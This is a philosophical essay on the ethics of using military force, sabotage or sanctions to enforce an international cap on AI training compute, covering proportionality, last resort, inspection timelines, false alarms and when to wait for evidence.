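Bombing a data centre would certainly do some harm. It might save everyone alive, but it would more probably save nobody, because the model would have been harmless or another project would soon have caught up. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, an enforcer has to weigh a few likely deaths and the risk of a war against a small chance of preventing billions of deaths. We assume for now that the enforcer has a just cause and the authority to act.

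### Harm to the liable and harm to everyone else

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan separates two limits that people often confuse. Narrow proportionality limits what a defender may do to people who have made themselves liable to some harm. For example, if you can avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the person about to pinch you, you have to accept the pinch. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable to it, and such harm can be justified only as the lesser evil.

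Force that exceeds the narrow limit isn't always wrong, because the excess may be justified as the lesser evil, as in Bazargan's account of the careful driver. No other justification is left for force that exceeds the wide limit, so it is wrong.

Each engineer on a large project contributes only a small share of the danger. McMahan imagines a thousand malicious people about to press buttons that will together torture one victim, with each press adding barely noticeable pain. He tentatively thinks that none of them is liable to be killed, because killing any one of them would spare the victim so little. AI engineers might make the same argument, but each one's share of the expected harm could be far larger. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), or 80,000 for each of a thousand engineers.

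The wide limit is much harder to satisfy because it protects the technician who doesn't know what the chips are being used to train, the people who live nearby, and most of those who would die if the strike led to war.

### Which goods and harms count

Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), argues that only the goods that belong to a war's just causes count in its favour. The Second World War ended the Depression, but economic recovery can't justify killing people. Nor can faster scientific research, or the satisfaction of soldiers who are bored with training. Harms have no such restriction, so damage to the economy or to science does count against a war.

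An American enforcer therefore could not count a longer American lead in AI, or extra sales for American chip companies, as a benefit of striking a Chinese project, but it would have to count the damage to the world's supply of electronics as a harm.

Hurka treats deterring future wrongdoers and disarming the present one as contributing causes, which cannot justify a war on their own but add to the case once some other cause is sufficient. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), he adds that the other cause must be serious. If a foreign government wrongly imprisons one of your citizens, you may not invade and justify the invasion by pointing to the future wars you have deterred. So if a training run is dangerous enough to give just cause for force, an enforcer may also count the deterrent effect on other governments that are thinking of breaking the cap. The enforcer may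 not count that effect if the run is only training a harmless weather model.

To help justify a war, a good result must also come from achieving the war's aim. The coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 helped to bring Israelis and Palestinians to the negotiating table, but Hurka thinks this did not help to justify the war, because it came from assembling the coalition and not from freeing Kuwait. Similarly, if governments joined to strike an AI project and their cooperation led to a trade agreement, the agreement would not help to justify the strike.

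Enforcers also need to decide what to compare the strike with. Hurka and McMahan both reject comparing it with whatever the enforcer would otherwise do, because almost any war would then look proportionate if the state waging it would otherwise commit a genocide. An enforcer therefore may not justify bombing a rival's data centre by arguing that it would otherwise race the rival to superintelligence and endanger everybody, since it could choose not to race. It may count the danger from the rival's project, because it does not control that project.

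### A test with numbers

Force passes the following test only if the deaths it can be expected to prevent exceed the deaths it can be expected to cause, after giving extra weight to the deaths it causes:

*p × r × D > k × (c + q × W)*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the project would cause a catastrophe | 1% |
| r | Share of that risk that the action removes | 10% |
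| D | Deaths in the catastrophe | 8 billion |
| c | Expected innocent deaths from the action itself | 500 |
| q | Chance that the action starts a major war | 1% |
| W | Deaths in that war | 500 million |
| k | Extra weight on harm one does over harm one allows | 1 or more |

These values are not estimates. Experts disagree widely about p, and most of the evidence on r and q comes from attacks on nuclear facilities.

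With these figures, the action averts 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths and causes 500 + 0.01 × 500 million, or about 5 million. It passes if a death one causes counts the same as a death one fails to prevent (k = 1), but fails if it counts twice as much (k = 2), because the right-hand side then rises to about 10 million.

Most philosophers who write about war would set k well above 2. McMahan thinks it would be wrong to destroy a military target if that saved 20 civilians but killed 10 others as a side effect. As an illustration, he supposes that killing five innocent people as a side effect of saving 100 is proportionate but killing six is not, which puts k between about 17 and 20. He calls this precision artificial. For killing people as a means, k would be higher. He suggests that killing five to save 300 might be wrong, though killing five to save 10,000 would not be.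 Hurka says that duty-based moralities permit directly killing one innocent person only to save "a hundred or a thousand". So destroying chips and unavoidably killing a technician would be easier to justify than killing civilians to frighten a government into stopping.

Suppose the chance of a major war is only 0.1%. The action would then cause about 500,000 expected deaths, and the ratio of deaths averted to deaths caused would rise to 16. The action would pass at k = 10 but fall just short of McMahan's illustrative standard. The next table gives the ratio for other values of r and q, with everything else unchanged. Force passes if the ratio is greater than k.

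| Share of risk removed (r) | War risk (q) 0.1% | War risk 1% | War risk 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |

The ratio varies by a factor of 5,000 across this table, although the project is equally dangerous in every cell. The number of people killed at the site hardly affects it. If 5,000 people died there instead of 500, the total expected deaths at a 1% risk of war would rise by about 0.1%. (An enforcer must still spare anyone it can, because killing people needlessly is wrong whatever the total.)

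On the original figures, p × r is one in a thousand and q is one in a hundred, so a thousand such strikes would, on average, prevent one catastrophe and start ten major wars.

An enforcer can do little about p, but its choice of target and method affects r and q. A strike that merely delays a project removes risk only if governments or researchers use the delay to make AI safer. As with private sabotage, r is close to zero if no treaty stops a competitor from taking the project's place, and it is negative if the surviving developers respond by hiding their work and cutting corners. The prospect of success is therefore part of proportionality, as Hurka points out, though Article XII never explicitly requires it.

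The chance of war depends mainly on whom the enforcer attacks. At k = 20 and r = 10%, force passes the test only if q is below about one in 1,250. A probability that low is conceivable for a country with no powerful allies, but very hard to believe for a nuclear power. Nuclear powers also have most of the chips, so the most dangerous projects are likely to be there. The test will therefore permit force more often against a weak country's small project than against a strong country's large one. This is unfair to the weak country, but the people a nuclear war would kill have the same claim not to be killed, no matter who started the dangerous project.

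### Who answers for retaliation

An enforcer might object that its target is responsible for any deaths caused by the target's retaliation. Hurka tests this idea on the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which gave NATO a just cause for war. If other people's wrongful choices removed all responsibility, there would have been no moral objection to NATO fighting even if it had known that the Soviet Union would respond with nuclear weapons, a conclusion Hurka finds very hard to accept.

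McMahan imagines an aggressor that threatens to destroy an ally's capital with a nuclear weapon unless its victim stops fighting. He thinks the most plausible view is that deaths someone else inflicts in response to your action count against it, but with reduced weight. He rejects both ignoring such deaths and treating them like deaths in an earthquake.

If deaths in a war of retaliation counted for half as much, the original ratio of 1.6 would double to 3.2, which would pass at k = 3 but not at any value close to McMahan's. The discount also depends on the retaliation being wrongful. A party to the treaty would break a promise by retaliating against a measured strike, but a non-party whose project was harmless might be defending itself against an unjustified attack, in which case the discount would seem unwarranted.

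The enforcer could also argue that its strike benefits the people it puts at risk. McMahan allows a benefit to offset a harm when both go to the same people. On the original figures, the strike reduces everybody's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 1,000. If the war deaths fell evenly across the world, the strike would add a one in 1,600 chance of dying in a war, so the average person would be slightly safer. But if all 500 million deaths fell on the United States and China, which together have about 1.75 billion people, each person there would face an added risk of about one in 350. That is nearly three times the risk that the strike removed, and people elsewhere would be safer at their expense.

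### The lost benefits of AI

The stopped project might have done a great deal of good. Suppose it would have led to medicines that save a million lives a year, and a strike delays them by six months. The delay would result in 500,000 deaths, as many as the expected deaths from a 0.1% risk of a war that kills 500 million people.

These deaths count, but they probably should not be multiplied by k. McMahan compares two attacks that each save 20 civilians. The first kills 10 other civilians and is disproportionate. The second kills 10 enemy soldiers who also work as surgeons and who would each have saved a civilian the next day. Ten civilians die as a result of either attack, but he thinks the second is proportionate, because preventing a rescue is less bad than killing. Someone who destroys an AI project that would have cured diseases similarly prevents rescues. At q = 0.1% and k = 10, the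 right-hand side of the test is about 5 million, and adding 500,000 does not bring it to 8 million. At k = 15, adding 500,000 brings it just over 8 million.

McMahan also gives more weight to benefits that relieve suffering than to benefits that make comfortable people richer, so lost medicines count for much more than lost profits. An enforcer can leave out of the losses whatever people could still achieve with models below the cap, but must count the gains that only a more capable model would have brought. Supporters of rapid AI development are right to insist on including these losses, but they would have to be very large to matter as much as the risk of war between nuclear powers.

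### Acting on misleading evidence

The test uses probabilities because the enforcer doesn't know what the project would have done. It may learn afterwards that the model could never have hurt anybody. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* uses Australian bushfires to explain how philosophers assess such decisions. Firefighters sometimes burn off vegetation to prevent worse fires. If the wind is about to change and carry the fire into a town, starting the burn is wrong relative to the facts, but it may still be permissible relative to the firefighters' evidence if they have no reason to expect the change.

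Judged by the facts, at least 99 in 100 strikes on projects with a 1% risk of catastrophe would be wrong, because those projects would not have caused one. An enforcer could defend these strikes only by the evidence it had at the time, and that defense assumes it was right that a training run was taking place. It should also expect to owe compensation for nearly every strike, and it could never show that it had saved anyone.

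Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that the probability of killing someone affects how wrong the killing is, even relative to the facts. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had good reason to think there was a 1% chance that someone was inside. In another, she could hear a voice that might have been a television, and the chance was 80%. Bruce dies in both versions, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more gravely in the second because she shows less respect for his life and makes his safety depend more on luck.

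Lazar applies the same reasoning to the chance that a victim is not liable to be killed. If a project is 99% likely to be harmless, its engineers are 99% likely to be no threat to anyone, which makes killing them much worse than killing the crew of a tank crossing a border. An enforcer could answer that exposing everyone to a 1% risk of death is wrong in itself. A man who aims a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs him even if the gun fires only one time in a hundred. I find that answer convincing for an engineer who knows the risk, but it doesn't show that the technician or the neighbour is liable to be killed.

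The test handles this uncertainty in the natural way, by comparing expected harm with expected good. Tomlin (2019), in *Subjective proportionality*, argues that this simple comparison is flawed. Suppose you can avoid a bruise by giving somebody a shove that has a tiny chance of killing him. The expected harm of the shove may be smaller than the bruise, but his death would be wildly out of proportion to it. Likewise, a strike's expected good may exceed its expected harm even though there is some chance that it starts a nuclear war when the target was only training a weather model.

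Averages can also mislead an enforcer that acts more than once. Tomlin's *Violence in Proportion* (2025) discusses, among other puzzles, how the proportionality of a single act relates to that of a whole course of conduct. Suppose an enforcer expects each strike to remove 10% of the risk and to carry a 0.05% chance of war. The ratio is about 32, so each strike passes at k = 20. But the project recovers every time, and after 20 strikes the enforcer has run a 1% chance of war. If the whole campaign has removed only 10% of the risk, its ratio is 1.6, far below 20. The enforcer should therefore apply the test to the whole campaign it is likely to fight.

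The most common argument for weighing deaths by their probability is that people who do so will get the best results in the long run. Lazar rejects this as a basis for duty-based ethics because it lets good ends justify wrongful means, although he thinks such an ethics can still use decision theory. The argument is particularly weak when the catastrophe is extinction, because there would be no long run in which to recover the loss.

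### Unlikely and distant threats

In *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, Peter Vallentyne sees no difference in principle between using defensive force against someone who is 90% likely to attack in two years and using it against someone who is 90% likely to attack in two minutes. The difference is only practical, since two years usually leave more ways to prevent the attack. He also thinks that if an attack would do enough harm, even a 1% chance of it in ten years' time could justify some defensive force.

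How much force is permissible depends on how responsible the target is for the threat. In one of Vallentyne's cases, a man is about to turn on a light, unaware that the switch will set off a bomb and cause you 10 units of harm. You can reduce the harm to yourself to one unit by inflicting two on him, or prevent it entirely by inflicting 10. Because he is not responsible, harm to him counts as much as harm to you, and you may inflict only two units. If he knew about the bomb and was fully responsible, you could inflict up to 12. An engineer who knowingly adds to a risk of extinction would fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how much she adds.

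Two features of Vallentyne's view limit the strong support it seems to give early enforcement. He believes in a nearly absolute ban on harming innocent bystanders, so he doubts that targeted killing is permissible in practice. In the terms of the test, he would set k extremely high for the neighbours of a data centre. He also means objective probabilities, not estimates based on what we happen to know, so an enforcer that relies on such estimates needs a different theory. If a model's weights and circumstances already determine what it will do, the objective chance of catastrophe is close to zero or one, even if our limited knowledge leads us to estimate 1%.

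### Very small probabilities of enormous loss

Taken at face value, the test allows some terrible things. If p is one in a million and there is no risk of war, removing 10% of the risk of catastrophe still averts 800 expected deaths, so at k = 20 an enforcer could kill 39 innocent people to do it. Somebody could claim that almost any large laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, and nobody could prove the number wrong. At p = 1%, and still no risk of war, the enforcer could kill nearly 400,000 innocent people.

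One remedy is an evidential threshold, which would forbid killing people to prevent a catastrophe unless the catastrophe was sufficiently likely. Criminal courts use such a threshold when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) argues that applying that standard to killing under uncertainty faces insurmountable obstacles, and finds decision theory more promising. The standard would be absurdly strict for AI, since it would forbid using lethal force to stop a project with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

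A lower threshold has a different defect. If enforcers ignored every risk below 1%, a hundred independent projects could each run a 0.9% risk, and the chance that at least one ended in catastrophe would be about 60%. A threshold for the quality of the evidence makes more sense. An enforcer would have to derive p from evidence such as tests of similar models or inspectors' findings about the project, and could not act on a number just because nobody had ruled it out.

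Others would put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be. Beyond a certain size, further losses would add little or nothing, so nobody could make up for a tiny probability by naming a bigger catastrophe. The limit is hard to defend when it discounts living people. If eight billion deaths counted as only two billion, the original ratio would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, but the people whose deaths no longer counted would have as much to lose as everyone else.

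The best reply is that using force also carries a small chance of enormous loss. A strike might lead to a war that ends civilisation, or drive AI projects into secret military programmes where nobody checks for safety. If p × r is one in 1,000 and k is 20, the chance that the strike itself leads to extinction must be below one in 20,000. If p is one in a million, that chance must be below one in 200 million, and nobody can credibly say that attacking another country is that safe. Comparing the two risks therefore rules out force in far-fetched cases without an arbitrary cut-off, while rightly still treating a project's 10% chance of killing everyone as a serious reason for force.

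### Whether future generations count

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another million years of humanity would mean 130 trillion more people. Counting them all in D would multiply the original ratio by about 16,000, and force would count as proportionate at almost any value of k.

Hurka holds that distance in time does not reduce a good's importance. If defending a country now will keep its citizens free in a century, that helps to justify the defence. But those citizens will exist whether or not the country is defended, whereas extinction would prevent future generations from existing at all. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't worse off. On the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever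 lives, the loss of trillions of good lives is by far the worst thing about extinction.

Even on the total view, counting future people supports force less than the figure of 16,000 suggests, because a major war could also end humanity. If one major war in a thousand would end humanity, the ratio with future people included is about 100. If one in ten would, the ratio is about 1, which is lower than the ratio for living people alone. Once future generations are included, the question is mostly how two chances of extinction compare.

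There is also a reason not to rely on future generations to justify a strike. The people it kills have rights, and it is doubtful whether people who may never exist have any. If the strike is proportionate only when future generations are counted, the enforcer would be killing living people on the basis of a disputed theory about possible people.

### Limited force and the risk of escalation

Most proposals for enforcement involve measures much smaller than a war, such as sabotage or a single air raid. Walzer coined the term *jus ad vim*, the just use of limited force, for the ethics of such measures. Braun, in *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* (2023), describes limited force as small in scale, short in duration and intended to avoid a large war. One of his examples is the American air strikes of 2017 in response to the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons. The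 strikes were meant to uphold an international rule, so they are a fairly close parallel to enforcing a compute limit.

Philosophers disagree about whether limited force needs its own rules, known as *jus ad vim*. Critics call such rules redundant because the ordinary just war criteria already cover small attacks. Braun also sees no need for a separate framework, though he agrees with Walzer that a few air strikes differ morally from the destruction of a city. A more practical worry is that governments will use force more often if it seems easy and contained. An AI treaty that lets any member carry out a quick strike on an empty building could have this effect.

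Daniel Brunstetter's *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021) makes a "presumption against escalation" the guiding principle. Renic's *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) adopts this principle but shares some of the critics' doubts about *jus ad vim*. On this view, limited force is a substitute for war and must not lead to one. The chance of escalation (q in the test) becomes a moral criterion in its own right, and a government that is unsure of that chance should hold back.

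Governments are usually unsure how a war will turn out. Renic points out that in February 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and badly underestimated their opponents' will to fight. The 2011 intervention in Libya began with the limited aim of protecting civilians and succeeded militarily, but the country then fell apart. Renic doubts that AI systems would make such forecasts reliable, since wars differ too much in what counts as success and depend on things like morale and luck. He also warns that precise-looking predictions could make leaders too confident and too ready to act.

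The same warning applies to the test. If an analyst can only narrow q to between 0.1% and 5%, the original ratio lies between 16 and 0.3, and the calculation is inconclusive. Under a presumption against escalation, the enforcer should use the high end of the range for q. It should not do the same for p, because it would be causing the war but only failing to prevent the catastrophe, and because governments about to use force have a long record of expecting it to go well.

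A presumption can be overcome. If there were good evidence that a project had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a strike would remove half of that risk, the strike would pass at k = 20 even if the chance of war were just under 20%. If the project's chance of killing everyone were 1%, the same strike would pass only if the chance of war were below about 0.4%.

The presumption also affects what an enforcer may do if its first strike fails. A government that believes extinction is at stake will find it very hard to stop after one raid, and its rival will know this. The government should therefore decide before it attacks how much force it is prepared to use in total, and apply the test to that amount.

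## Last resort when time may be short

A strike that passes the proportionality test can still fail the requirement of last resort, which rules out force when a milder measure would work. If a phone call would persuade a government to stop a dangerous training run, bombing its data centre would be wrong, however many lives the bombing would save. The requirement is hard to apply to AI because milder measures take time, and an enforcer may not know how much time it has.

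### What last resort requires

The literal reading of last resort requires a state to try everything else before using force. The philosopher Helen Frowe gives this as a standard view. Aloyo (2015), in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, argues that it can't be right, and quotes Walzer's objection that "there is always something else to do". A government can always hold another round of talks or leave sanctions in place for another month. The literal reading also requires a state to try measures that have almost no chance of working, even while people are dying.

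Last resort makes better sense as a comparison of harms. Hurka's version in *Proportionality and Necessity* forbids a war if less destructive means could have achieved the same benefits. But the milder option is usually a little less likely to work, and Hurka's wording doesn't settle whether war is permissible in that case.

Lazar argues in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) that a defender has to compare his options in pairs and ask whether the extra danger he removes justifies the extra harm he risks doing. Force is therefore unnecessary if a much less harmful option would work nearly as well. In his example, a man can stop a murderous attacker by shooting her dead, which has a 90% chance of success, or by disarming her and breaking her rib, which has a 50% chance. Lazar rejects the rule that any chance of success is good enough, because the man would then have to disarm her even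 if that had only a 10% chance of saving him. He also rejects the rule that a defender may always choose the most effective option, because the man could then kill her even if disarming her had an 85% chance of success.

Lazar judges the defender by the evidence available to him. If pressing a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier, but he had no reason to know the button was there, he did not kill unnecessarily. Governments can't use this excuse so easily, because they employ diplomats and engineers to look for alternatives to force.

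Aloyo would drop the last resort requirement because proportionality can already require states to choose the least harmful policy. He imagines that negotiations could have ended the Rwandan genocide in two weeks. The killers murdered about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days, so more than 100,000 would have died during the talks. If an armed intervention would have killed far fewer innocent people, a rule requiring talks first would have been a bad one. Walzer defends last resort because war brings horrors that nobody can foresee. Aloyo replies that a proportionality judgement can include the risk of such horrors.

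He is right in principle, but a separate last-resort requirement is useful in practice because it makes a government name the alternatives and explain why each would fail. In *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, Lango (2014) argues that those who want to fight must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that every serious non-military plan would fail, be disproportionate or be much worse than war.

The alternatives include what several states could do together. In another of Lazar's cases, three people each face a murderer. Alone, each can survive only by killing his own attacker, but together they could overpower all three attackers without killing anyone. Lazar thinks that if the three can act as a group, the group acts wrongly by killing, even if each member reasonably expected the others not to cooperate. Treaty members can also act as a group. An air strike might be the least harmful way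 for one member to stop a project alone, even though the whole coalition could have stopped it by withholding spare parts and offering a deal. Article XII makes this mistake easy because it lets a party act without asking the others.

### How much extra risk to accept

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people. An air strike would remove 90% of that risk, and cyber sabotage would remove 85%. The strike would avert 4 million more expected deaths than sabotage, which seems a decisive reason to choose the strike.

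But suppose the strike is also more likely to start a war that would kill 500 million people. If a death one causes counts 20 times as much as a death one fails to prevent, the strike is necessary only if it adds less than 0.04% to the chance of war:

*4 million ÷ (20 × 500 million) = 0.04%*

Against a nuclear power, the enforcer should almost certainly choose sabotage. Everyone on earth would then bear an extra one in 2,000 risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, to spare the people the war would have killed.

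Lazar thinks defenders must sometimes accept more danger to spare a bystander, though this is a lot to ask. In his example, the attacker will use a bystander as a human shield if the defender shoots, but not if the defender takes the riskier option of trying to disarm the attacker. An enforcer is in a more awkward position because it accepts the extra risk on behalf of billions of people, who have agreed neither to that risk nor to the risk of war.

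Lazar also argues that the requirement becomes stricter when the defender is unsure whether there is an unjust threat at all, or whether the people he would harm are liable. He must then give more weight to harming them and less to the danger he averts. In an extreme case, he might have to use nonviolent means that will probably fail. But Lazar thinks war needs a more permissive standard than self-defence, since otherwise hardly any killing in war could be justified. That reasoning is less persuasive for enforcing a compute limit, where the engineers intend no harm and the threat may not exist.

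### When sanctions do more harm than a strike

Article XII puts sanctions before Protective Actions except in emergencies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* defines sanctions as the politically motivated withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations. Aloyo imagines a war and sanctions that are equally likely to achieve a just cause, where the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. A rule that always puts peaceful measures first would require choosing the sanctions. He points to the UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which by some disputed estimates killed very large numbers of people, many of them children.

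For an AI project, the comparison depends mostly on whom the enforcer confronts. A narrow strike on an isolated country's data centre might kill fifty people, while broad sanctions might kill thousands by keeping medicines out of its hospitals. If there is almost no risk of war, the strike does less harm. Against a nuclear power, even a 0.1% chance of the war described above means 500,000 expected deaths, so sanctions would usually do less harm.

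Fabre examines when sanctions are permissible in *Economic Statecraft* (2018). She holds that people have a presumptive right to trade across borders, so a state that interferes needs a justification, and the protection of human rights can provide one. Hecht's 2020 review of *Economic Statecraft* distinguishes three grounds on which Fabre would impose the costs of sanctions on people. Applied to an AI treaty, they cover different groups:

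- A company that knowingly supplies a project endangering everyone has no right to that trade, so sanctions do not wrong it.
- Firms and consumers who do not contribute to the danger may still owe help to those at risk, and can be required to bear moderate costs.
- A nurse in the target country whose hospital can't buy equipment may owe nothing. Sanctions can be justified to her only as a lesser evil.

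These grounds apply only if the project threatens people's rights.

Governments often can't tell in advance how much harm sanctions will do. When they can't, Fabre would usually err on the side of not imposing them, because she thinks wrongfully doing harm is worse than wrongfully allowing it. She prefers "very limited, highly targeted sanctions" against those who contribute most to the wrong.

In a review of Fabre's *Economic Statecraft*, the philosopher Christian Barry objects that a government whose companies keep trading with a wrongdoer may be helping to cause harm, not just allowing it. The objection is particularly strong for AI chips. A country that sells chips to an illegal project is helping to build it, so refusing to sell them needs much less justification than blocking food or oil. Barry also thinks Fabre says too little about how deaths caused by sanctions compare with killings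 in war. Joy Gordon, a critic of the Iraq sanctions, doubts that the difference matters much to the people who suffer.

Sanctions also work slowly. If they take a year to hurt, they cannot stop a training run that ends next month, though the threat of them can discourage a government from starting one. A treaty should therefore announce them in advance. Once a run is under way, an enforcer need not wait for sanctions that would plainly come too late.

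### Inspection deadlines and breakout time

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to complete a prohibited project. Scher and colleagues give no figure in months for superintelligence. They concede that a country with existing AI chips might need little time, and suggest that it might need a decade or more if the world dismantled both AI chips and the industry that makes them. They would rather keep the chips for safe uses and monitor them.

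The time needed for a single training run is easier to calculate. At full speed, the figures are roughly these:

| H100s in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The draft's dispute procedure allows five days for an explanation and 24 hours to admit inspectors, so it takes about six days if the Executive Council decides immediately. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times the limit. A party with credible information can request an inspection without first asking for an explanation, which could cut the wait to about a day.

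The United States and China, as founders, can each block an inspection, so even the fastest timetable is useless against a site that either wants to protect. Neither the inspection article nor the dispute article sets a deadline for the Council's decision. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for the explanation alone, so their deadlines are strict by ordinary diplomatic standards.

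Six days may be fast enough to prevent a catastrophe, even though it is too slow to prevent a breach. For last resort, the relevant deadline is the latest moment at which anyone could still stop the harm. If a four-month training run began yesterday, the other parties have time for a week of questions, but they may not if it began in secret almost four months ago. They also may not know when it started.

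Enforcers may not know about the site at all. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more cautious about deliberate concealment. It says nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. It estimates that the owners of about a million AI chips might remain untraced, which puts a rough upper bound on the largest secret cluster.

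The time available may also shrink while everyone obeys the treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rivals. Neither improves its best model, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A rival that broke the agreement later could therefore catch up faster than one that broke it on the first day. The draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production to slow this buildup. Such a cap would make force less likely by leaving more time for inspections.

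### False alarms

Before a government attacks a suspected site, it should ask how often its evidence would point to an innocent one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Suppose intelligence agencies suspect all 500 and that 2% of them, or ten, are in breach. A test flags 90% of real breaches and 5% of innocent sites. (These rates are invented, since no public figures exist.)

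The test flags nine of the ten guilty sites, which sounds impressive. But it also flags 5% of the other 490, which is about 24. The chance that a flagged site is really in breach is only 27%:

*(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%*

An enforcer that bombed every flagged site would destroy about 24 compliant data centres along with nine that were in breach. A second independent test with the same error rates would again flag about eight of the nine but only about one of the 24, so the chance that a site flagged twice is in breach rises to 87%.

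The second test is valuable only because it is independent of the first. If whatever fooled the first test has a 50% chance of fooling the second, the figure is 40%. One satellite image of cooling towers and a technician's report are worth more than two images of the same towers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several sources of evidence, including infrared images, suppliers' records, whistleblowers and inspections. It also describes a declaration that could itself arouse suspicion, such as a major AI company's claim to be spending $1 billion on computing for weather simulations.

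The result also depends on how common breaches are. If most countries obey the treaty, most alarms will be false. For example, if only one site in 500 is in breach, a site with two independent positives is still only 39% likely to be in breach.

This lowers the value of a strike. The proportionality test in the previous section assumed that the project existed and had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is only a 27% chance that the enforcer has found such a project, the overall chance of a catastrophe falls to 0.27%, and the ratio of deaths averted to deaths caused falls from 1.6 to 0.43. The strike would kill the same people and carry much the same risk of war whether or not the site housed one.

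An inspection would resolve most of this doubt with little harm beyond some embarrassment and a few leaked secrets, so it should usually come before force. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory. That would cover all of the roughly 33 flagged sites if they were spread across several countries, but not if they were all in one. Announcing an inspection also warns the violator. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before inspectors enter, but that would not stop someone from sending a model's weights over a network.

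### What a refusal proves

Even an innocent government may have reasons to keep inspectors out. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley thinks AI monitoring will have the same problem, because the access that reassures a rival can also show that rival what to attack in a later war.

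A government's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of a breach if innocent governments would often refuse too. Suppose a site has been flagged once, so the chance of a breach is 27%. If 80% of violators and 20% of innocent governments would turn inspectors away, a refusal raises that chance to about 60%. If the site is a military data centre, and 60% of innocent governments would refuse, the chance rises only to 33%. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, yet the countries that invaded in 2003 found none of the stockpiles they expected.

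A government with secrets to protect can offer alternatives, such as readings of its electricity use or inspectors from a neutral country. The draft already allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Refusing every alternative is much stronger evidence of a breach than refusing one team of American or Chinese inspectors. Even then, the refusal is evidence about how the chips are being used, and only weak evidence of how dangerous the finished model would be.

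### Waiting for more evidence

Some people argue that an uncertain enforcer should wait because it will soon know more, but waiting helps only if the evidence arrives while the enforcer can still use it. Others argue that it should act because nobody can correct a mistake after everyone is dead. The deaths a strike causes are also irreversible, so the same concern counts against acting.

Imagine 100 sites that have each been flagged once, of which 27 are in breach. An enforcer could strike them all now, or spend a week inspecting them and strike only the guilty ones. Count the harm of one strike as one unit, including its risk of war and the extra weight on harm one does. Let *m* be the number of units of harm that a strike averts on average, so that a strike with *m* = 1 only just passes the proportionality test. Waiting spares 73 innocent sites and so saves 73 units. If *d* is the chance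 that a week's delay makes a strike on a guilty site useless, waiting costs 100 × *m* × *d*. The enforcer should therefore wait if:

*d < 0.73 ÷ m*

The next table gives the highest value of *d* at which waiting is still better, for sites flagged once and for sites flagged twice.

| Harm averted compared with harm done (*m*) | Flagged once (27% in breach) | Flagged twice (87% in breach) |
| --- | --- | --- |
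| 1 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.73% | 0.13% |

If a strike is barely justified, the enforcer should wait unless waiting would probably mean acting too late. If a strike would avert 100 times as much harm as it causes, even a 1% chance of being too late is a reason to act now. So acting early is right only when a strike would avert far more harm than it causes and there is a real chance that the opportunity will disappear. The risk of war counts as part of the harm caused, so the first condition is much harder to meet against a nuclear power.

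The calculation assumes that inspectors will find the truth. They can probably establish whether a cluster is training a model above the cap, but they are much less likely to learn whether the model will be dangerous, because nobody can yet reliably predict that. Waiting for their findings is therefore a good way to settle whether the treaty was breached, but it would do little to settle whether the breach would lead to catastrophe.

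Delay can also make later force more harmful. Aloyo describes a leader who uses months of sanctions to build up his army, so the eventual war kills more people than an early one would have. An AI project could use the time to copy its model to other sites, and a single strike would then no longer be enough to stop it.

Walzer's problem returns here in a different form, because waiting one more week nearly always looks worthwhile. If each week carries a 5% chance of missing the last opportunity to act, waiting ten times carries about a 40% chance. A government that wants to strike can abuse the opposite argument by claiming that time is running out. The parties should therefore agree in advance what evidence would end the waiting, and anyone who claims that only days remain should have to show how many chips are running and when they started.

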